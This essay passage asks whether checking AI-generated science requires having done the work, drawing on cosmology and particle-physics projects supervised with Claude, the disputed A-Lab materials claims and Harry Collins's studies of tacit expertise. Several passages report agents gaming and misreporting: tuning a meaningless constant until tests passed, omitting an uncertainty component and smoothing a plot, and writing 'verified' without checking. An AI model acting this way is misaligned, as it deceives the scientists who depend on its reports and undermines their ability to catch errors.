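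Trusted software written by someone else can serve as the second method. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how well this works in a project similar to the hypothetical student's. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code over 57 sessions as it wrote about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. An established program already made the same predictions, so the agent could compare its numbers with the correct ones throughout.

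Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent fixed ten without help, including errors in units and in copied formulas. It did this by adjusting its code until its numbers agreed with the older program's. Nguyen sped up two more fixes by noticing that some quantities were the wrong size. The remaining three required his judgement as a physicist.

One was a structural mistake. Some predictions were off by 8 to 86 percent, and the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients without success. Its code assumed that the motions of galaxies blur a feature of the clustering pattern equally in all directions, but the blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight. Nguyen first asked the agent in general terms to reconsider its approach, but it kept its design. After he named the missing physics, it rewrote the code in one session. The comparison had shown all along that something was wrong, but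 the agent could not work out the cause.

The comparison missed another error completely. To remove a remaining discrepancy of 1 to 2 percent, the agent multiplied part of a formula by 0.27, a value it had found by trying many numbers, and all the tests then passed. Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory and learned that it corresponded to nothing. When he set it to zero, the errors rose above 1 percent again, which suggested that the number had been compensating for a fault elsewhere. Removing a genuine term would also have made the predictions worse, so the test was convincing only because Nguyen knew that the theory contained no such term. The correct repair took three lines of code and needed no adjustable number.

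This evidence comes from one project, and Nguyen classified his own interventions. He also thinks developers could automate part of what he did by making agents justify every number they tune. Still, a student with the same reference program would have seen the tests pass, and could have rejected the result only by knowing what the theory allows.

Sometimes nobody outside a company can repeat the work in full. In *Computers can help us to do science*, the Oxford astrophysicist Stevance points out that getting the same output from a model twice is not enough. Other scientists must also be able to reproduce its training, which they cannot do if the developer keeps the data private. Stevance recommends trying to make a result fail to find where it breaks down.

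### Experiments and data audits

A physical experiment can expose a false prediction, however convincing the reasoning behind it. For example, the liver drugs that Peltz and Co-Scientist picked were tested in the laboratory. Whoever ran the tests needed expertise in experiments but did not need to know how the agent had chosen its drugs. The skill premise is therefore false in this case if "skill" means expertise in generating hypotheses.

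Automation can change that expertise too. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a panel discussion, Nicole Nelson, who studies scientific methods at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described how it changes pipetting. A person who draws up an air bubble can hear it, or see that too little liquid has come out. When a robot does the pipetting, someone has to spot the bubble in a pressure graph. Nelson noted that many people could read such a graph without ever having used a pipette. A checker therefore doesn't need pipetting experience to catch this error.

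Scientists can still misread an experiment. The chemists who disputed the A-Lab's claims objected largely to its interpretation of X-ray measurements. A successful prediction can also have a wrong explanation. And since laboratories cannot test every idea that AI generates, scientists have to use the other checks to choose which ones to test.

A statistical audit looks for signs of trouble in the data and the analysis. Some checks take only arithmetic. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. Other problems don't show in the finished result. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. An auditor who sees only that effect can't tell how many tests were run, so she needs a log of everything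 the agent tried.

Auditors also have to know where the data came from. Nelson told the Data & Society panel that scientists used to trust data partly because they knew the colleague who had produced them. With very large datasets, scientists have to judge the data by statistical properties, which takes different skills from judging whether an experimenter used appropriate controls. Someone with only the statistical skills could approve a tidy dataset from a badly designed experiment.

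On the same panel, Kristin Branson, who applies machine learning to neuroscience at the Janelia Research Campus, said that biased errors can do more harm than random ones. Suppose a program counts birds at two sites with 1,000 birds each and misses 1 percent overall. If it misses ten at each site, the comparison is still correct. If all 20 missed birds are at the shadier site, researchers will see a 2 percent difference that doesn't exist. The overall error rate is the same in both cases. An ecologist would be more likely than a statistician to suspect that shade affected the count.

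### Relying on a track record

People often trust a system because it has usually been right, without checking the individual result. This check takes the least effort and can be reasonable. If a system has solved 100 problems without an error, its true error rate is probably below about 3 percent, provided that the next problem comes from the same population as the first 100. Branson told the Data & Society panel that this condition is the difficulty in science. She can see an approach work on a hundred problems, but "I don't know what like my own problem means".

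Relying on a system's track record takes enough knowledge of the field to judge whether a new problem resembles the old ones. Nguyen's agent had a good record on copied formulas and units, but that did not show how it would handle missing physics. A track record also stops applying when the system changes, and Stevance worries that a company might withdraw the version a scientist relies on and replace it with one that behaves differently. Someone must also have checked the earlier results by other means, because a lack of complaints does not show that they were correct.

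| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What its user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Wrong units, impossible trends, answers off by a large factor | Wrong answers that look reasonable | Very little for units; otherwise, what to expect and why |
| Reading line by line | Skipped steps, invented terms, hidden adjustments | Mistakes the reader would also make; bad data | The methods, well enough to follow each step |
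| Independent method | Errors specific to one method or program | Errors common to both | A second method, and which assumptions the two share |
| Physical experiment | False predictions, whatever the reasoning | Misread measurements; wrong explanations of correct predictions | How to design the experiment and interpret it |
| Statistical audit | Impossible numbers, fragile findings and, with a full log, selective reporting | Consistent data from a badly designed study | Statistics, and how the data arose |
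| Track record | Systems that often fail on similar problems | Rare errors and unfamiliar problems | Whether the new problem resembles the old ones |

### What Schwartz caught

*Vibe physics* is Matthew Schwartz's account of the calculation he supervised in the last two weeks of December 2025. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. When the C-parameter is three quarters, the usual approximations give nonsensical predictions. Schwartz wanted Claude Opus 4.5 to correct the prediction at that value, and he gave it only written instructions. He chose a problem that would suit a second-year doctoral student and that he was confident he could solve himself.

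A careful and persistent student could have found some of the errors by comparing one document with another. Claude wrote that it was ready for the second stage of the project when it had done only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. Formulas in the draft did not match Claude's notes, and its verification documents contained invented coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

A faked plot was harder to detect. Schwartz had asked for a band showing the uncertainty from three parts of the calculation. Claude decided that one part varied too much and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as he had hoped. A student who compared the code with the instructions could have noticed the missing part, but she would first have had to distrust a plot that looked right. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so nobody could have spotted the fake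 by its appearance.

Claude also couldn't identify which tests to run on its results. Schwartz had to request the standard ones in his field, such as checking that the new formula reduces to simpler, established results in the appropriate limits. Each test revealed bugs and took Claude only about five minutes. A student with a list of these tests could have requested them too, but she would then have had to judge whether Claude had really done them, because it sometimes wrote "verified" without checking anything.

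Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work, but when he went through the calculations himself he found terms that all three had missed. One problem was a leftover log(4π), which the models could not resolve because they misapplied a standard convention for removing infinities. The convention exists partly to absorb such terms, so a student who had worked through a course in quantum field theory might well have recognised the problem.

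The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. His finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), describes several features that distinguish the C-parameter from related quantities physicists had already studied. A reader who didn't know about such differences would have had no reason to object to a borrowed formula. A second-year student would almost certainly have missed the error unless she had already spent months deriving the formula herself.

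In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, Karamanis concludes that with Bob in charge the paper would have been wrong "and neither of them would have known." He is probably right about the paper, because one undetected error in its central formula would have ruined it. But he gives expertise too much credit, since catching several of the errors took patience and suspicion more than decades of practice. Years of hand calculation may well explain why Schwartz distrusted the ln(3) term, but Schwartz writes only that it "seemed off".

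Nobody gave the same drafts to a student, so we can only guess what she would have caught. The account also covers only the errors that Schwartz found, and it appeared on the website of the company that makes Claude. It does suggest that checking a result can take far less time than producing it but require nearly as much knowledge. Schwartz estimates that the calculation would have taken him three to five months without AI, compared with the two weeks he spent supervising Claude. The instruction that led Claude to repair the central formula was two sentences long, but he needed hours of work to be sure he had found the problem.

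## How experts found errors in the results of an autonomous laboratory

Schwartz could read Claude's notes and code and ask for more tests, but the chemists who disputed the results of the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had only the published paper, its graphs and its structure files. They still found faults that the laboratory's software, its scientists and the journal's reviewers had let through. Their work shows the kind of expertise needed to catch a machine's errors.

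The A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Software chooses ingredients for a target compound by comparing it with published recipes. Robots then mix the ingredients, bake them, grind the product and measure it with X-rays, and other software uses the measurement to identify what the powder contains. If the target makes up less than half of the powder, the system tries another recipe. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the laboratory tested 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds. They called the compounds "novel" and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previously reported synthesis.

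### What X-rays show about a powder

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. When X-rays hit it, the waves scattered by different atoms cancel in most directions, but at certain angles they arrive in step and produce a peak in intensity. For parallel layers of atoms a distance d apart, this happens when 2d sin θ = nλ, where θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number. Widely spaced layers therefore give peaks at small angles.

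A powder contains many tiny crystals that point in every direction, so the instrument can record all the peaks on one graph of intensity against 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms are where in the unit, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

Different structures can produce the same graph, so analysts work backwards from a guess. In Rietveld refinement, they choose a candidate structure (or several, for a mixture), calculate its pattern, and adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms and the share of each component until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A number called Rwp sums up the remaining mismatch:

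Rwp = √[ Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w(y_measured)² ]

Here y is the intensity at each angle, and w gives more weight to more precise readings. A low Rwp means the candidate fits well, but another candidate that nobody tried might fit just as well.

In the A-Lab dispute, the rival candidate structures often differ only in whether their atoms are ordered. Suppose potassium replaces half of the sodium in table salt. The crystal is disordered if the potassium takes sodium's positions at random, and ordered if the two elements alternate in a regular pattern. Ordering can make the pattern repeat over a longer distance, just as a floor of alternating black and white tiles repeats every two tiles instead of every one. A longer repeat can add diffraction peaks, often at small angles, or change the heights of existing ones. These changes may be too small to see if the two elements have almost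 the same number of electrons, as tin (50) and antimony (51) do.

This distinction caused trouble because the A-Lab team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of compounds with calculated properties. The calculations have to put a definite atom in each position, so the database contains only ordered structures. The team selected compounds marked as "theoretical", meaning they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals. A material that chemists have made for decades in disordered form can therefore appear in the Materials Project as an ordered compound that nobody has made.

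### What the reanalysis found

Da Silva and colleagues recount that the dispute became widely known through posts on X by Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London. Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full reanalysis. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) praised the robotics, since Google DeepMind had predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals and making so many candidates by hand would be extremely laborious. But they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

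The experts examined 43 compounds, the 41 from the autonomous run and two that the Berkeley team had made afterwards with human help. They traced the published graphs with software rather than working from the original measurements, and reconstructed each measured curve by adding the calculated curve to the published difference between the two. They acknowledge that this gave them poorer data than the original.

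For 36 of the 43, the Berkeley team had reported that the target made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of those 36 analyses, and more than one in many of them.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 | What a checker needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated curve fits very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | The ability to compare two curves |
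| The structure fitted to the data differs from the predicted one | 8 | The ability to read and compare structure files |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Knowledge of which elements mix, which peaks would reveal order and what chemists have already made |
| The compound is the predicted one, but others had already reported it | 3 | A thorough literature search |

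The third fault is the basis for their most striking finding, that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, shows how they reached this conclusion. The Materials Project predicts an ordered version, in which magnesium and nickel occupy their positions in a regular arrangement. In 1995 Taguchi and colleagues reported a disordered compound with the same composition, in which the two metals share those positions at random. The diffraction patterns of the two versions differ most clearly in the height of a peak at 18.4 degrees, which is 33 percent of the tallest peak's height for the disordered crystal and 59 percent for the ordered one.

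The A-Lab had fitted the ordered structure, whose calculated peak at 18.4 degrees was much too high. The fitted curve also almost completely missed a measured peak just above 30 degrees. A known nickel-manganese oxide has a peak there, but the known disordered compound and the simple oxides of magnesium and nickel do not. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the powder was probably a mixture of known materials.

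The experts accepted that the laboratory had made three of its targets as predicted, though other researchers had reported all three by the time the paper appeared. The evidence was convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, and the A-Lab deserves credit for it. The first recipes produced glassy samples or compounds that tended not to react further. The software inferred which intermediate compounds to avoid and found a route with a 75 percent yield. The Berkeley team says the paper describing the same compound as a natural mineral came out after they had submitted their own.

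### What the critics had to know

A careful student without much training could spot some of the faults, such as a tall peak that the calculated curve does not reach. Working out what the peak means is harder. For example, the A-Lab team claimed to have made KMn₃O₆, but Leeman and colleagues proposed a different layered oxide, K₀.₃MnO₂. They knew this oxide forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800 °C, and that the A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C.

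For other compounds, the experts had to recognise that the measurement could not show whether the A-Lab had made the predicted structure. Five targets were ordered versions of lead-antimony oxides, relatives of the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had described in 1985 and 1986. For the one containing tin, the predicted and known structures have almost identical patterns, so even an excellent fit could not show which one was in the powder. For an oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper, order would produce an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. Nothing on the graph looks wrong in that case, so a checker would notice the problem only if they knew to look for that peak.

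They also had to know when to distrust the statistics. A slightly wrong peak shape is usually harmless, but it can worsen the fit as much as a missing peak, which may mean that the whole structure is wrong. Leeman and colleagues therefore insist that no value of Rwp is enough to show that a structure is even approximately correct. Yet Szymanski and colleagues trained the A-Lab's refinement software on eight patterns from a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and rewarded it for lowering Rwp in as few steps as possible. The reward did not depend on whether a known material would explain the data equally well.

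This supports the skill premise, but only for some skills. The critics needed expertise in interpreting diffraction patterns, the step that the software had taken over, and a broad knowledge of inorganic chemistry. They did not need to know how to build a robot or train a neural network. Much of the knowledge they needed is in databases and old papers, so the case is weaker evidence for the practice premise.

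Expertise alone was not enough to catch the errors. The Berkeley team included experienced materials scientists, and they analysed some of the poor fits by hand. Where they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and counted the synthesis as a success if that version fitted. So they had noticed the disorder that their critics later pointed out, but they apparently did not ask whether the disordered version was already known. In most of these cases, Leeman and colleagues found it in the standard catalogue.

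### What the correction concedes and what it leaves open

*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) withdrew one compound because they had mistakenly included it in the software's training data, which left 40 reported successes. They then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform's results were correct for 36 of the 40 and that the evidence for the other four was inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis. The success rate fell from 71 percent (41 of 58) to 63 percent (36 of 57). The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same set as the 36 in the critics' table, which included two made with human help and left out compounds that made up less than half of the powder.

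The team also gave up the claim of novelty as most readers had understood it. They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials" and wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." This explanation is only partly convincing. The original paper did describe the targets as new to the laboratory, but the same sentence added that 52 of them had no previous synthesis reports, which is a claim about science. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets.

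One group could count 36 successes and the other no new materials because they were mostly answering different questions. In the corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a synthesis counts as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. Suppose a powder has the right composition and crystal framework, but its magnesium and nickel are mixed at random. Szymanski and colleagues would count it as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call it a known material and reject the claim that the predicted compound had been made. Both descriptions could be correct, but the critics object to treating ordered and disordered versions as equivalent because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

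Some disagreements concern what the samples contain, not only definitions. Leeman and colleagues fitted the diffraction pattern for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ with a known chromium-free phosphate and separate chromium oxide. If they are right, the chromium need not have entered the target crystal. In their fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a known disordered compound with the target's composition makes up only 21 percent of the powder by weight. The Berkeley team says that none of its 36 successes can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, though many samples also contain prominent by-products.

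Neither analysis is conclusive. The critics worked from traced graphs and published almost two years before the correction, so their analysis does not address the new fits. The Berkeley team had the original data but was checking its own claims, and it relied on the same X-ray measurements. Leeman and colleagues had recommended measuring the chemical composition of new materials as well as their structure. For a compound like the phosphate, measuring the elements within individual grains could show where the chromium went.

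Later accounts have simplified the story, sometimes in the A-Lab's favor and sometimes against it. A February 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, perhaps because it was finished before the correction appeared. In June, da Silva and colleagues described the critics' findings and the correction but left out the 36 results that the Berkeley team had confirmed.

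### Who repairs and checks these laboratories now

The manual reanalysis matched the software's result for 36 of 40 reported successes, or 90 percent, which gives a rough idea of how well the software interpreted its measurements. The figure is for software from 2023 and comes from the group that built it. It covers only reported successes, so it leaves out any target the software failed to recognise. In the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues describe the automated analysis as generally reliable at identifying a powder's main component but not always conclusive about mixtures. They recommend better algorithms for impurities, along with electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Leeman and colleagues were harsher in 2024, judging automated Rietveld analysis "not yet reliable".

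*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab has become faster and now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. People set the direction of the research and still have to verify and interpret the results. They also do the repairs. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

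Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of about 3.9 percent over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, accounted for 89 percent of the faults, and staff could fix most of them by following prepared instructions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also keeps people involved. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an AI system there that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. The system checks its own work but still needs an expert.

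A misidentified crystal triggers no alert, so someone has to look for it. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people must analyse every sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. Even in 2023, the A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. An expert who spent an hour on each diffraction pattern would need more than two working days to check one day's output.

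## Whether judging a result requires having done the work

Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, whose groups reanalysed the A-Lab's results, both run laboratories that make and measure crystals. That experience probably helped them see what was wrong, but it doesn't prove that judging a result requires having done the work, because almost everyone who can judge a diffraction pattern has also produced some. A real test needs people who can judge the work or do it, but not both. Since the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied people who have read all about a technique and still can't make it work, and people who have never done the work but can talk about it like an expert. His later work undercuts much of what his early work seems to show.

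### Knowledge that papers leave out

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to laboratories. An experienced researcher may recognise that a curve has the wrong shape, or that a result looks too clean, without being able to say exactly why. If people catch a machine's errors this way, no checklist can replace their experience.

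Some tacit knowledge, however, is knowledge that nobody has written down. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, put into formulas, diagrams or instructions. Chemists could publish their failed experiments, for example, but mostly leave them in notebooks. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failures. The model then chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did. So the records already contained a good part of what those chemists had learned at the bench.

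In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) tracked down seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

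In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained one reason why lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. The diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how far apart they should be. The capacitor is heavy, so people who worked from the diagram put it on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

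Even the experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory gave visitors equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found the electrodes impossible to machine. But another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

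Some of what the papers left out was secret rather than tacit. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth." The bigger problem for the practice premise is that these scientists were trying to build lasers, not to check them, and nobody needed tacit knowledge to see that a laser wasn't working.

### Learning to distrust a steady reading

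Collins's sapphire study is closer to validation, because the scientists couldn't tell from a reading whether it was right. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the crystal divided by the energy lost in each vibration. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. At that value, the crystal loses only about one part in 64 million of its energy per vibration. No Western laboratory had measured a Q above about 50 million. The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and watch the vibration fade. Friction in the thread or its clamp also drains energy, so a low reading may be due to that friction rather than to the sapphire.

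In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls "Checkhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. The Glasgow group then worked alone with a crystal he had left behind, trying 20 different suspensions in three weeks, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed the Russian results. He came back in 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

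Collins sorts what passes between scientists on such visits into five kinds. Several of the sapphire examples fit more than one of them.

| Kind of knowledge | Why papers leave it out | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The authors keep it secret or have no space for it | Exploratory runs need only half the usual pumping time |
| Mismatched salience | Author and reader pay attention to different things | A very short thread saves many wasted runs |
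| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | How much grease to leave on the thread |
| Unrecognised | The authors don't know that it matters | Which kind of silk to use |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | None, because both groups already shared the culture of physics |

Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow notebooks began to record whose grease the group had used. But the group said they had mainly learned patience. Earlier, if several runs gave the same figure, they would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a figure. The group had to learn that a repeatable result can still be wrong, and roughly how much effort it takes to find out. This lesson in validation is the best support in Collins's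 early work for the practice premise.

However, they learned this by working beside someone who already knew, and Collins thinks much of it could be written down. He suggests that papers should say how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it takes now. Scientists would still develop new techniques that nobody fully understands yet.

The Glasgow group also accepted the Russian result before they could reproduce it, because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him. Their trust let them avoid what Collins calls the "experimenters' regress", in which scientists who disagree about what the right result is can't use the result to decide who did the experiment properly. But if the Russians had been wrong, the group would have wasted another year because of that trust.

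### A craft with about fifty practitioners

Nuclear weapons designers have long had to judge the output of computers. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers about how they did it. Their programs had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, but according to *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie's book that includes the study, designers thought the programs captured 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A program might predict a test correctly for reasons nobody understood, then be completely wrong in other circumstances. Something similar happened when Nguyen's agent tuned a meaningless number until its tests passed.

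Test explosions were too few and too expensive to settle every question. Younger designers therefore took their simulation results to senior colleagues who had been through many tests. One designer tried to put all the designers' knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic." A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

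MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to redo much of the original work. They support this with the example of the Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American design. The Soviet team still had to redo the calculations and experiments, and took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the original had taken.

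Some of those four years went into building an atomic industry, which tacit knowledge could not have provided. Later national programmes also seem to have succeeded in their first tests, mostly without much help from earlier ones, so one community can apparently recover what another loses. The designers who stressed their own judgement were also resisting a ban on nuclear testing at the time. MacKenzie acknowledges this, and also that poor judgement matters less with simpler, heavier bombs. Even so, people learned to judge a computer's output by seeing that output fail, and their knowledge could have been lost when a few dozen of them retired.

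### Judging without doing

The strongest objection to the practice premise comes from Collins himself. In the 1990s, while studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, he noticed that he could argue with them about physics although he couldn't do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a field, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. They argue that a community needs both language and practice to develop its understanding, but that an individual can acquire that understanding from conversation alone. Peer reviewers, managers of technical projects, and coaches who never played their sport all depend on this ability.

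Collins and Evans also proposed a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, that in any test using only language, someone who has learned entirely by talking could in principle do as well as someone who does the work. They say they didn't really believe this and ran experiments to find out where it failed.

The experiments are a version of the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group puts written questions to another member and to a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. Blind people who pretend to be sighted do much better than sighted people who pretend to be blind. Blind people have spent their lives listening to sighted people talk about what they see, while most sighted people have rarely heard blind people discuss their experience. So people can learn to talk convincingly about seeing without having seen, if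 they have spent enough time in conversation with people who can see.

Before the tests with blind people, Collins tried the game on himself. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a different physicist in the field each answered them. Nine more physicists read the answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

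By 2015 he was attending only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. This time nine people answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
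|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave one another. His own marking is more relevant here, because a validator has to recognise a good answer, not produce one. His scores separated the gravitational-wave physicists from the other two groups about as clearly as the physicists' scores did. The social scientists who didn't know his work gave everyone roughly the same score.

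If these results hold up, the practice premise is false as stated, because Collins had never practised. But the tests were small, and Collins was both their main subject and the person who had proposed the theory. In the first test, he and his colleagues also banned mathematical questions and edited out signs of style. The questions covered physics on which specialists largely agreed, which someone could learn by listening to them, and none required finding an error in a new piece of work.

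Collins came closer to real validation in an argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that noise would not stop the full-size detector from working, and that the full-size detector would get the rest of its sensitivity from being a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the laser light that the full-size detector would need. It had not. He then asked whether the new arrangement could add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it could, but considered such noise a tedious engineering problem, not a fundamental one. It was a good question, and an outsider who had only read a clear explanation of the physics probably would not have asked it. But Collins was relying on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he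 could not have calculated how large the noise would be. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, he ended up in another argument with the physicists, and he now calls the attempt futile.

### The professor, the referee and the critic

A professor who runs a research group but last did an experiment twenty years ago may still be good at spotting her students' mistakes. It's hard to say whether this skill comes from her old practice or from talking with her students every week. Collins and Evans are unsure whether managers like her are interactional experts or are drawing on "referred expertise", which people bring from earlier work. Both probably matter, since her years at the bench taught her how experiments go wrong, as Checkhov taught the Glasgow group, and her students keep her up to date.

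The effect of losing these conversations is clearer. One of the 2015 questions was why a proposed detector should be underground, and Collins marked down the physicists' correct answers because his own knowledge was out of date. He believed the main reason was the changing gravitational pull of moving air on the detector's mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground matter more. The professor's knowledge stays current as long as her students do the work and tell her about it. If agents do the analysis and the students only pass on the results, her conversations with them will teach her much less.

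These tests cast the most doubt on referees from neighbouring fields. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, yet as a group they scored 2.4 points per answer, barely above "unconvincing" and not much better than the social scientists' 2.1. The one who did best had attended the gravitational-wave physicists' seminars for years and had read their papers for review and policy committees. Collins also asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One gave the specialists clearly higher marks than everyone else, and the other's marks were close to random. A real referee would do better because she has the paper in front of her and can look things up, but being a scientist in another field seems to help surprisingly little. According to *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017), the astrophysicists who moved into gravitational-wave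 research before the first detection brought their old expertise but still had to learn the new field's language.

Referees from outside a field also can't tell whom to believe. Other physicists had rejected Joseph Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it. To an outsider it looked like work that might win a Nobel Prize, but specialists ignored it because Weber had written it. Judging a paper by its author is quick and sometimes unfair, and it doesn't work for checking an AI agent, which produces good and bad analyses under the same name and in the same confident prose.

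Someone who has never done the work can evidently judge it well, since Collins did. But he spent about ten years going to almost every conference and workshop the physicists held, which is longer than most doctorates take. Learning by talking to experts is therefore not a faster way for a university to train checkers. Collins and Evans do not settle how much faster people learn if they also do some of the work.

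### If nobody does the work

Interactional experts depend on talking with people who do the work. Collins and Evans call this kind of expertise "parasitical" because a field's language would wither or become distorted if nobody who did the work still spoke it. They say this idea needs testing, and at least one philosopher disputes it. But Collins's mistake about moving air shows one person's grasp of the language becoming distorted within a few years, and he still had physicists to correct him.

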